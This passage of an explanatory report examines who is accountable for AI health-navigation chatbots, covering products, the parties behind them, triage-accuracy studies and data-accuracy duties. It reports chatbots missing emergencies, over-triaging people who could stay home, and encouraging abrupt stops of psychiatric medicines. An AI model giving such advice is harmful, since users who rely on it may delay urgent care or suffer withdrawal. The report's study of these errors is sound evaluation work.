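# Accountability for AI Health-Navigation Software: Should It Carry a Physician's or a Medical Device's Duties?

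## What is health-navigation software, and who stands behind it?

Health-navigation software uses information about a person, such as symptoms, medical records and watch readings, to estimate their state of health and suggest what to do next. It may suggest waiting, changing a habit or seeing a doctor. People use it on their own phones and computers, often with no clinician involved. Here, "health navigator" means such a product, and "developer" means the company that designs it and offers it to the public, even if another company built the AI model inside. In 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered health navigators in the United States, and Apple launched one as a research study.

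A doctor who gives the same kind of advice as health-navigation software holds a licence and owes the patient competent care. A company that makes a regulated medical device must show that the device is safe and works. It is an open question which of these duties the software's developer has or should have.

### The navigation loop

The idea owes much to the computer scientist Ramesh Jain of the University of California, Irvine. In *A Navigational Approach to Health*, Jain (2018) compared an ordinary doctor's visit with car navigation. Unlike printed directions, a GPS navigator keeps measuring where the car is and reroutes around traffic. At a doctor's visit, an assistant takes the patient's temperature and blood pressure. The doctor asks questions, orders tests, estimates what is wrong and how severe it is, and prescribes a treatment, which the patient then tries to follow at home. Usually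 nobody checks whether the patient does so until the next visit, so Jain called the process an open loop, which sensors in phones and watches could close.

Nag and Jain (2019) turned the comparison into a definition. Personal health navigation, in their account, runs as a cycle:

1. The user sets a health goal.
2. The system measures the user, through sensors, digital traces and the user's own reports.
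3. It estimates the user's present state of health from those measurements, from medical knowledge and from a model of that particular person.
4. It chooses a route, dividing the distance between the present state and the goal into smaller steps.
5. It guides the user to the next step, taking the user's situation into account.
6. The user, or a machine, acts.
7. The system measures again, whether or not the user followed the advice, and revises the next step.

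One example of a health goal is a healthy pregnancy, which experts would split into six stages, from preconception to the period after birth. Preconception requires adequate nutrition, including minerals such as iron. If breakfast supplies too little iron, the system has to make up the shortfall in the day's other meals.

Action can be automatic, as when a glucose monitor works with an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes. More often a person has to act, and people forget, misunderstand and give in to temptation. Nag and Jain therefore wanted navigators to use nudges, small cues that steer a choice without forcing it, and to explain each suggestion and offer alternatives. Unlike a medical encyclopedia, such a navigator is meant to change what its user does.

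Jain's earlier paper limited the loop to non-emergencies. In an emergency, the system would guide the user to nearby help, which works only if the system can recognize an emergency. Jain also hoped to estimate health on a continuous scale without naming a disease, but acknowledged that in current medical practice this step is the same as diagnosis.

### The comparison with physicians and devices

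At the end of their article, Nag and Jain wrote that developers would directly affect users' health, which put them in "a parallel position with responsibilities similar to a physician or medical device". The argument is based on this effect and does not depend on whether a developer holds a licence, signs a contract or advertises a medical purpose.

A physician personally owes duties to a patient, whereas the duties attached to a device fall on its manufacturer. Nag and Jain did not say which duties they had in mind, or whether a developer should carry one set or both. They did ask that the bias in a system's data, its range of application and its potential for error be understood before anyone used it. They also wanted users to control the sharing of their data and to be protected against discrimination and self-incrimination. To enforce all this, they suggested technical tools, including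 distributed ledgers, biometric authentication and encryption. Such tools can help establish who opened or altered a record, but they cannot determine who is responsible for bad advice.

The two authors said explicitly that accountability for creating and using health data, and the various parties' rights in that data, needed further exploration. They also counted a contraception app, which US and European authorities had approved in 2018, as the first mobile health navigator, so device regulators already oversaw at least one product of this type when they wrote.

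*Personal Care Utility (PCU)* (Abbasian and Jain, 2025) proposes a later version of the idea that is closer to the products now on sale. It describes a conversational adviser for the 8,759 hours a year that a person spends outside the clinic, compared with roughly one hour inside it. The adviser would combine sensor readings, the user's own reports, moods inferred from voice and face, information from conversations, and clinical records. It would also apply built-in rules for transparency, accountability and auditability as it runs. This makes accountability partly an engineering requirement, but a person or organization must still answer for the software when a rule fails.

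### The products on offer

Consumer health navigators grew from several starting points. Symptom checkers work mainly from what the user reports about an illness. Amazon's Health AI assistant for members of One Medical, its primary-care business, differs from a standard symptom checker by drawing on the member's existing medical data (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Coaching apps began with wearable sensors. In May 2026, Google turned the Fitbit app into the Google Health app, which *A new era for your wellness* (Helgren, 2026) presented together with a coach that runs on Google's Gemini model.

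People were already discussing their health with general chatbots before companies added personal data. OpenAI opened a separate health space to a limited group in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported the launch of Microsoft's Copilot Health in March. In July, OpenAI began a general US release and stopped separating health from other conversations (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). More than 70% of the early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. With permission, ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, including one about choosing a restaurant for a person with an allergy. This makes the health navigator hard to distinguish from the general assistant.

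In March, Amazon extended access to Health AI from One Medical members to customers of its website and shopping app. The assistant can explain records, book appointments and manage prescriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Scales Health AI Assistant to All US Customers*. TechTarget grouped it with Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare as chatbots that answer in the context of a person's records. Apple followed on November 15, 2026, launching a study app with plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States, Landi (2026) reported in *HLTH26*. Apple said the app would answer health questions only from trusted medical research, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

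The companies' own web pages describe what information the main products read and what the products are for. These pages include OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (current in December 2026), Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, and an Amazon product page.

| Product | Availability in the US | What it can read | Purpose given to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Free and paid plans, since July 2026 | Apple Health and Android's Health Connect, with the wearables that feed them; provider portals; One Medical; the lab-testing company Function Health | OpenAI: to support medical care, not replace it; not for diagnosis or treatment |
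| Copilot Health | Preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers, as of June 2026 | Wearables; records from a network of more than 50,000 provider organisations | Microsoft: to inform users, spot trends and prepare them for a doctor's visit; not to diagnose or treat |
| Google Health app and coach | Since May 2026; the coach needs a subscription | Fitbit and Pixel Watch, hundreds of other apps and devices, medical records | Helgren: to help users keep or improve a healthy lifestyle; not for medical purposes |
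| Amazon Health AI | One Medical members since January 2026, other Amazon customers from March | In the One Medical version, records, lab results and current medications | Amazon: personalised health guidance, with a link to the care team when a patient needs clinical expertise |

Several of these purposes are hard to reconcile with the features. Microsoft tells users that Copilot Health is not for diagnosis, but on the same page invites them to discuss what their symptoms might mean and what kind of care to look for. The wording matters legally because regulators judge a product partly by its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it.

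The products also do more than answer questions. Copilot Health shows cards with an observation from the user's data or a small action to try that week. ChatGPT can send an unprompted update when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the sensor data. Amazon's assistant can book appointments itself.

Usage figures are large, but they count everyone who asks a chatbot about health, not only people who use it for navigation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) had cited an earlier OpenAI figure of 230 million. Both numbers include people who connect no medical records. Three hundred million is close to the whole US population, and OpenAI offers Health only in the United States, so most of these people probably have no records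 connected to it. Rock Health, a digital-health investment and research firm, gives a better guide to the American market in its newsletter *Doctor Who?*. Its survey found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, double the share a year before, which would be about 85 million people. The number who have let a chatbot read their medical records is presumably much smaller.

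### The parties behind one answer

A single piece of advice from a health navigator can depend on six parties:

- The sensor maker sells the watch or ring that takes the reading.
- The record holder is the clinic, hospital or laboratory that keeps the person's medical file.
- The data connector carries the file to the navigator. Microsoft uses a company called HealthEx, and at its January launch OpenAI named one called b.well.
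- The foundation-model company supplies the general-purpose AI model that composes the answer.
- The developer decides what the navigator may read, when it should ask for more and when it should send someone to a doctor.
- The user sets the goal, grants access, corrects mistakes and acts on the advice.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google makes the watch, the model and the navigator. Amazon develops Health AI and owns the clinics that hold many of the records Health AI reads. In Apple's study, however, the startup OpenEvidence supplies the underlying clinical AI and Apple supplies the app. The name on the screen may also belong to a company that did not build the service. Rock Health described a Counsel Health product that lets health plans and brands such as Oura, which makes a sensor ring, embed physician-supervised AI care in their own offerings.

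Information can go missing at each handover, and developers warn users about this. OpenAI says that some apps' own scores may not transfer, and that a medication may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. A user can correct the list inside ChatGPT, but the correction does not reach the clinic's file, so the two records then differ. Microsoft notes that the HealthEx network does not include every provider. Google cautions that the records it stores may be incomplete or inaccurate. These warnings leave much of the checking to users, who are often the least able to do it.

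Liu and Liu argue that this spread of roles makes it difficult in practice to attribute responsibility for harm from health chatbots that the public uses directly. They think a warm conversational manner adds to the problem because it leads users to expect care that no person or institution is clearly in a position to give. They propose assigning responsibility according to control. The foundation-model company would answer for the model's basic safety and documentation, and the company that offers the product to the public would answer for safeguards suited to its use. This approach works best where one party is clearly responsible for each failure.

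### A woman, a watch and an old medication list

A hypothetical case shows how easily responsibility for a failure becomes unclear. A woman takes a drug that slows the heart. One afternoon she feels dizzy, and her watch correctly shows a low pulse. She describes the dizziness to a health navigator that can read both her watch and her medical records, but its medication list is out of date and omits the drug. The navigator treats the low pulse as harmless and advises her to rest, when she needs urgent care. She rests, faints that evening and injures herself in the fall.

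This kind of advice is called under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the person's condition requires. The case is not evidence of how often navigators make this mistake, but it shows the weak point in Jain's boundary. The software was supposed to hand emergencies over to someone else, and it did not recognise this one.

The watch worked correctly. The medicine list was out of date, perhaps because the clinic was slow to enter the prescription, the connector delivered a stale copy, the navigator did not refresh its own copy, or the woman skipped the screen for reviewing her medicines. None of these fully explains the advice, because a nurse on the telephone would probably have asked a dizzy caller with a slow pulse what she was taking, whatever the file showed. The navigator's failure to ask could come from the foundation model, the developer's instructions to it, or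 both.

### Four meanings of accountability

People who ask who is accountable to this woman may have any of four things in mind.

Permission before sale concerns the product. A regulator or an independent certifier decides whether the navigator may reach the public, and on what evidence. In this case, the question is whether the company had to show anyone outside it how the software handled dizziness with a slow pulse before she could use it.

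Professional duty concerns an adviser's relationship with one particular person. A doctor who heard the woman's account would have to ask about her medicines, recognise the danger and send her for care, and a licensing board could discipline one who did not. It is much less clear whether a company owes her a comparable duty, because it has told her its product is not for diagnosis.

To settle compensation after the fall, a court, an insurer or a public fund decides who pays for the injury. That decision may depend on proof that a particular party was careless or that a product was defective. With six parties and an uncertain cause, that proof could be expensive to assemble.

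Control of data covers who may collect and use the medication list, who must keep it accurate, and who can correct or delete it. Nag and Jain expressly left this issue for further work. Their comparison with a physician mainly concerns professional duty, and their comparison with a device mainly concerns permission before sale. They did not discuss compensation.

Liu and Liu proposed a measure for each of the four: certification that gets stricter as risk increases, a heightened duty of care towards people who use a product without a clinician, insurance or no-fault payments, and consent rules that tighten as the data become more sensitive. They presented the duty of care as an ethical position and the routes for enforcing certification as concepts that institutions have not yet validated.

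A developer can meet one of these demands and fail another. The woman might have had complete control of her data and still received the same advice. A regulator might have cleared the navigator on good evidence, and she could still have been the exception that the testing missed. Paying for her injury would not by itself oblige the developer to change how the navigator responds to the next dizzy user.

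## How often does it guide people wrongly?

Nobody knows how often health navigators give dangerous advice in ordinary use. Researchers have measured errors on written test cases, where the share of emergencies missed ranged from none to more than half, depending on the illness, the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The best-known figure comes from a January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, the early version of OpenAI's health space. It recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies, but the test's emergencies covered only two illnesses. In an Oxford experiment, chatbots that could name a relevant illness almost every time on their own did much worse when members of the public used them.

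### The test of ChatGPT Health

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from January 9 to 11, starting two days after its launch. In the press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), their hospital system, Mount Sinai, called the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

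The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios across 21 clinical areas. They presented each scenario once with only symptoms and history, and once with added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, which made 60 cases. They then varied four details in every case: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care, and a misleading comment, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. This produced 16 versions of each case, which the researchers call "conditions". The 60 cases in 16 versions gave 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

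To set the right answers, one author gathered clinical guidelines for each scenario, with 85 citations from 58 professional bodies. Three doctors, all co-authors, then independently assigned each scenario one of four levels of urgency. Their agreement was very high (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The main results come from the 30 scenarios where the evidence supported a single level. In the other 30, two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, so the researchers analysed them separately.

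| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the least urgent and most urgent cases. It gave advice that was too urgent, known as over-triage, in 83 of the 128 responses about people who could have stayed at home. Most of these responses were one level too urgent, and none sent the person to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

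The four emergency cases covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Some responses noted the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five all came from the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, where some responses identified the condition but still treated it as something a clinic could handle.

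The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It missed none of them in 128 responses. Ramaswamy told Digital Health Insights that the product "struggled in more nuanced situations where the danger is not immediately obvious".

The product's stated confidence may not help users spot a bad answer. The researchers required it to say how confident it was, but once they allowed for the difficulty of each case, its stated confidence did not predict whether it was right. In borderline cases, the urgency level changed in 13.3% of responses when a misleading comment was added, compared with 3.3% without one. Only slightly more than half of all these changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the range the doctors had accepted.

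Warnings about suicide were inconsistent. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses about a man who had thought of taking pills, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to his case. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 suicide-related cases.

The study found no significant difference by race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out. Its data are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 review that found demographic bias in 22 of 24 studies of other models, which is a reason to keep checking.

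### Disputes over the 52% figure

*Nature Medicine* published the study along with a *Peer Review File* (2026) containing the referees' reports and the authors' replies. One referee objected that the main claim rested on four emergency cases. The authors agreed that the sample limited their precision, but said that the failures were unambiguous and could cause real harm. In response, they added the textbook emergencies. The referee then remarked that the combined results looked better than the paper had first suggested. Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% is a real-world rate, because the authors did not choose the six illnesses to match the emergencies that users actually bring.

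The same referee pointed out that the count of 960 responses overstates the size of the test. Changing a patient's race or sex rarely changed the advice, so the 16 versions of a case were closer to repeats than to 16 separate cases.

Two referees doubted that real users write like the test cases, and one also questioned the forced choice among four letters. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that the study took one recommendation from one message. The authors replied that a fixed format let them change one detail at a time and score the answers consistently. They acknowledged that they had not tried other wordings. They also argued that the product would be unlikely to do better with real users' partial accounts than with their complete, well-organised cases. This reply does not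 fully answer the objection, because a chatbot can ask a real user for missing details and the test told it not to.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered. They gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used both the original prompt and a version rewritten in the words a patient would use, and asked for either a single letter or an ordinary written answer. Two AI models then assigned each written answer to one of the four levels.

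| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy over all the cases changed little between formats, but the emergency figure was three times as high in the highest format as in the lowest. Much of that difference came from sorting written advice into four categories. Every written answer that counted as under-triage was put in the 24–48 hour category, although many included advice to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. About 60% of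 all written answers contained conditional advice of this kind, and 37% included a question for the patient.

This does not establish that ordinary conversation is safer than an exam. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the same paper that natural conversation "rescues" performance, but they withdrew that as a general claim after the larger test. A conditional answer also leaves the user to judge which condition applies. Someone short of breath may read "be seen today" and never reach the sentence about when to go sooner. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for patient-facing chatbots, treats mixed signals about what to do as a safety problem in themselves, and cites a national survey in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy.

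The answer key is also open to dispute. A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed a sample of the written answers without seeing the AI models' labels, and did not think the asthma case, which produced most of the original errors, clearly required an emergency department. The sample was small, though, and only one doctor reviewed it. Ketoacidosis with laboratory results is a clearer test, because Ramaswamy and colleagues regard the condition as an emergency by definition. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that case in 5 of 16 responses, while the six models in the later test sent the patient to the emergency department every time, in all four formats. Those six may be better models, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia.

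The 52% figure is therefore good evidence that a publicly available product made serious errors on particular cases, but it doesn't reliably indicate what share of emergencies health navigators miss.

### What people achieve with a chatbot

A correct answer helps only if the user describes the problem well enough to get it and then acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment, run from the University of Oxford, with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the illnesses a reader should consider for each.

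Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a level of care and named the illnesses behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

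When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant illness in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. GPT-4o chose the right level most often, in 64.7% of cases. People using the same models named a relevant illness in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than these people at naming illnesses and about as well at choosing care. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

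In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots named a relevant illness in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, depending on the model, but many users did not include it in their final answer. On average a chatbot suggested 2.2 illnesses, about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking out the correct ones.

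Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One chatbot reply correctly recommended emergency care, but the other advised lying down in a dark room.

Doctors deal with missing facts by asking for them. The woman with the slow pulse and the outdated medication list needed this kind of questioning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this stage, because whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one.

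The experiment is a limited guide to the products of late 2026. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere. Participants acted out illnesses they did not have, so they could not notice a new symptom or feel afraid. The chatbots also had no access to medical records. A navigator that reads records could find medical history that the user forgets to mention, but it would still depend on the user for most current symptoms. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using those models would do better too.

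### Tests of newer models

OpenAI has changed its product since January. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), it reported that its GPT-5.5 Instant model was better at recognising when a person may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context, the two weaknesses that the outside studies had identified. OpenAI based this claim on its own evaluation, which involved doctors and assessed the model's answers, not what happened to users afterwards.

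Outside researchers have moved towards testing whole conversations, but mostly with software playing the patient. *SIM-UT* (October 2026) evaluates triage chatbots with simulated users. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) describes an emergency triage tool that asks follow-up questions and writes a summary for clinicians. In its main set-up, GPT-5.2 ran the tool, played the patient and judged the result. People also carried out a separate evaluation.

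Simulation lets a developer run thousands of conversations before release, and it corrects a fault in single-message tests, but it may still overstate how well the product works with real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models in place of the human participants, and the simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human result. The simulated users also varied far less than people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong. Their success at naming illnesses in a given scenario did not predict how well real people had done. A good score with simulated patients therefore justifies a trial with people but cannot replace one.

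Results for mental-health emergencies can vary widely between tests. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested a range of chatbots in April on 112 cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. In one comparison condition, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but were right on only 42.0% and 45.5% of all cases, and their advice was on average too urgent. A chatbot can catch every emergency by being overcautious in other cases, so an under-triage rate means little without the over-triage rate. The result is compatible with the missing banners in ChatGPT Health, because the April test measured the chatbots' advice, while the banner is a separate safeguard on OpenAI's platform.

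Errors also occur outside triage. Liu and Liu point to case reports in which chatbots encouraged people to stop psychiatric medicines abruptly, which can cause withdrawal or relapse. Such reports establish that the error happens, but not how often.

### Doctors, nurse lines and web searches

An error rate is easier to judge against the alternatives, since doctors also miss emergencies and many people would otherwise consult a search engine or nobody. Bean and colleagues provide the best comparison with web searching, because chatbot users and web searchers faced the same scenarios. The 2024 chatbots gave people no measurable advantage in choosing care.

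There is much less evidence comparing the software with doctors. In both *Nature Medicine* studies, doctors wrote the answer key, but no other doctors took the test. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed the two studies for the centre's website and judged that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). That is a reasonable expert opinion, but neither study tested it.

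An older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023), used information from 37 real emergency department patients. It counted advice as unsafe when it was less urgent than doctors judged necessary. The rates of unsafe advice were 14% for the symptom checker Ada, 19% for WebMD's, 22% for ChatGPT running GPT-4 and 41% for the older GPT-3.5. With 37 patients, the difference between 14% and 22% is three people. The doctors' judgment was again the standard, so the figures do not show how often a single doctor would have made the same mistake.

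The nearest comparison with telephone triage covers only psychiatric emergencies. In *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4 with clinicians on 22 written cases, with telephone services in mind. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the cases. A fair comparison with a general nurse line would need real callers with all kinds of complaints, and follow-up to learn who was actually ill.

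*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a review of the wider field in which symptom checkers, AI models and laypeople all had moderate and variable triage accuracy, and again none was clearly best. The reviewers recommended judging each tool for a specific use and group of users.

### Evidence of benefit

A navigator could help by sending people to care sooner, correctly reassuring those who can stay at home, or preparing people for appointments. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, add that it could explain test results and support people with chronic illness between visits. They acknowledge that there is still little direct evidence that it improves patient participation or health literacy. They also warn that it can cause false alarms or false reassurance when its assessment of urgency is poorly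 calibrated.

The best evidence for correct reassurance comes from the critical study of ChatGPT Health. For people who could safely stay at home, the product recommended more care than they needed 95.3% of the time when it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% of the time when it also had objective findings. For example, it usually told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor. Once the case included a negative strep test and a normal white-cell count, it told him to monitor himself at home in all 16 responses. This supports the idea behind health navigators, that personal data can improve the advice.

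More data did not help in every case. In the emergency cases, under-triage was 56.2% with test results and 46.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the suicide case, adding normal blood tests made the crisis banner disappear. So a developer cannot assume that connecting more records makes every part of its product safer.

None of these tests shows that navigators bring people to care earlier. To measure that, researchers would have to offer a navigator to some people and not to others, then compare how soon those with serious illnesses reached treatment and how they fared.

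### Why the number of injuries is unknown

One referee of the ChatGPT Health study argued that emergencies are not the main use of such a product, since most people in real danger would call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some would consult the product anyway, and that even rare failures add up among millions of users. Both points can be true, because the number of missed emergencies depends on three quantities:

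missed emergencies = conversations × share that are emergencies × under-triage rate

The table applies this to one million conversations. **All of its numbers are invented** and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Share of conversations that are emergencies | 5% under-triage | 20% under-triage | 50% under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1,000 emergencies) | 50 missed | 200 missed | 500 missed |
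| 1% (10,000 emergencies) | 500 missed | 2,000 missed | 5,000 missed |
| 5% (50,000 emergencies) | 2,500 missed | 10,000 missed | 25,000 missed |

The number of emergencies a product misses depends on how common they are as well as on its miss rate. In a million conversations, a product that misses half of all emergencies would miss 500 if one conversation in a thousand were an emergency, as would a product that misses 5% if one in a hundred were. Over-triage, which means directing people to more urgent care than they need, increases with the number of non-emergency conversations. If 1% of the million conversations are emergencies and the software sends 2% of the others to hospital, that makes 19,800 unnecessary visits.

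Published usage figures do not supply the missing share. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, but OpenAI says health use includes questions about insurance, habits and preparing for appointments. The error rate also depends on the mix of emergencies, since the same product caught every textbook stroke but missed most of the asthma attacks.

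A missed emergency also doesn't always lead to injury. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the software misses 2,000 emergencies and half of those users delay care they would otherwise have sought at once. If delay injures one in 20 of them, the software's misses injure 50 people. But suppose the software also persuades 1,500 other people with emergencies to go to hospital when they had planned to wait. At the same rate of injury, it prevents 75 injuries, more than it causes. If it persuades only 500, it prevents 25, fewer than it causes. No published test has measured how many injuries such software causes or prevents.

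The information needed to replace these guesses is split between developers and hospitals. The developer has the conversation but usually does not learn what happened next, and the hospital that treats the patient may never hear that a chatbot was consulted. The user may die, or may recover and have little reason to report the bad advice. Makers of regulated medical devices must report certain serious incidents, but a developer whose product falls outside device law generally has no such duty. The editors of *Nature Medicine* asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, and the researchers replied that none were available.

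Developers could supply part of the answer. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it can evidently search its conversations for one type of emergency and count them. A similar count for chest pain or breathing trouble would give a rough idea of how often emergencies arise, and messaging a sample of those users afterward could show how many sought care. Liu and Liu go further and propose harmful-event reporting, regular audits and independent safety evaluations after release. Lawsuits already reveal some individual injuries, but not how many other people received the same advice or how many of them it helped.

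## Who answers for the health data it creates and uses?

No single party answers for all the data behind a health navigator's advice. In the United States, a clinic has legal duties over a patient's record, but those duties usually don't cover a copy the patient sends to a consumer app. The app's developer is bound by consumer-protection law, state statutes and its own promises, most of which concern who sees the data rather than whether it is accurate. European law applies to whoever decides how to use the data and also requires them to keep it accurate.

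### One pulse reading and its copies

Suppose the dizzy woman's navigator handles data as Health in ChatGPT does. Her watch shines light into her wrist, and its software turns the changing reflection into a pulse rate. The watch maker's app passes the pulse rate to Apple Health, the data store on her iPhone. OpenAI gives owners of Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices this same route. With her permission, ChatGPT copies the pulse rate to OpenAI's systems. Her medical records arrive separately through the connector b.well, and she reviews a stored profile of her conditions, medications and family history. When she types that she feels dizzy, the software uses her words, the pulse rate and the profile to write an answer.

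By then the reading may exist in four places: the watch maker's account, Apple Health, OpenAI's synced copy and the text of the conversation. If she has switched on ChatGPT's memory, ChatGPT can also save a note from the conversation that affects later chats. If she disconnects Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but the conversation stays until she deletes it.

The answer draws on four kinds of data, and her power over each is different.

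| Kind of data | Example | Who can check it | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | The pulse from the watch | The woman, by counting her own pulse; the watch maker, by testing the sensor | Nobody can redo a past reading, but she can take another | The woman, separately in each place that holds a copy |
| Reported | "I feel dizzy" | Only the woman | The woman, by telling the software | The woman, by deleting the conversation and any memory made from it |
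| Imported | The clinic's medication list | The woman and the clinic | The clinic corrects the original; she corrects the profile in the app | She can remove the app's copy, but the clinic keeps its own |
| Inferred | The judgment that her slow pulse is harmless | Mainly the developer, which can examine how the software reached it | She can object, if she ever sees it | She can delete the text, but not what a model has already learned from it |

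A clinic generally needs a patient's written authorization to sell identifiable records. No general federal law stops a consumer app from selling any of the four kinds of data within the United States, so the limits come from state law and the company's own promises.

Inferred data are the hardest to govern because the person never supplied them. Health navigation depends on them because the "present state of health" in Nag and Jain's loop is an estimate. Their proposed model of each user would also predict behaviour and risk, including the risk of self-harm or of harming others, and could draw on inputs such as shopping, search history and location. They wanted technical protection against "reverse inference", which means working backwards from a system's output to private facts about a person.

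A health inference can cause harm even when it is correct. EPIC, a Washington research and advocacy group, told federal health officials in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that companies use health inferences to target advertisements and set individual prices. A woman may have told nobody about her heart condition, but her app can infer it, and she cannot dispute an inference she doesn't know about.

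### Keeping a list secret and keeping it right

A duty of confidentiality limits who may see or use data, while a duty of accuracy requires someone to take care that the data are true, current and complete. A party can meet one duty without meeting the other, as the woman's medication list shows. Even if the clinic, the connector and the developer had all encrypted the list and shown it to nobody else, it would still have lacked the drug that explained her slow pulse. If one of them had sold an accurate, complete list to an advertiser, she would have lost privacy, but the advice might have been sound.

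Protecting a user's privacy can leave the navigator with incomplete data. A user who disconnects it from her clinic to keep her records private also stops it from receiving new prescriptions.

American law gives her some help correcting the original list. Under the privacy rule issued under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, she can ask a clinic to amend her record. The clinic normally has 60 days to act. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but she can then add a statement of disagreement. If it accepts, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people she says received the old version and need the new one. This procedure is useful for a lasting error, but it is far too slow to help on the afternoon she feels dizzy, and it starts only when she notices the mistake.

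Federal privacy law sets no general accuracy standard for the copy of a user's health data in the app. By contrast, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" in their reports on people. A developer whose app reads medication lists has no equivalent federal duty merely because it holds them. It may face a negligence claim, but only if an outdated list leads to a user's injury.

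Developers leave this checking largely to users. OpenAI asks users to confirm or update their medications when they first connect their records. This is little help to an older patient who connected her records because she could not keep track of her twelve prescriptions.

### Where HIPAA stops

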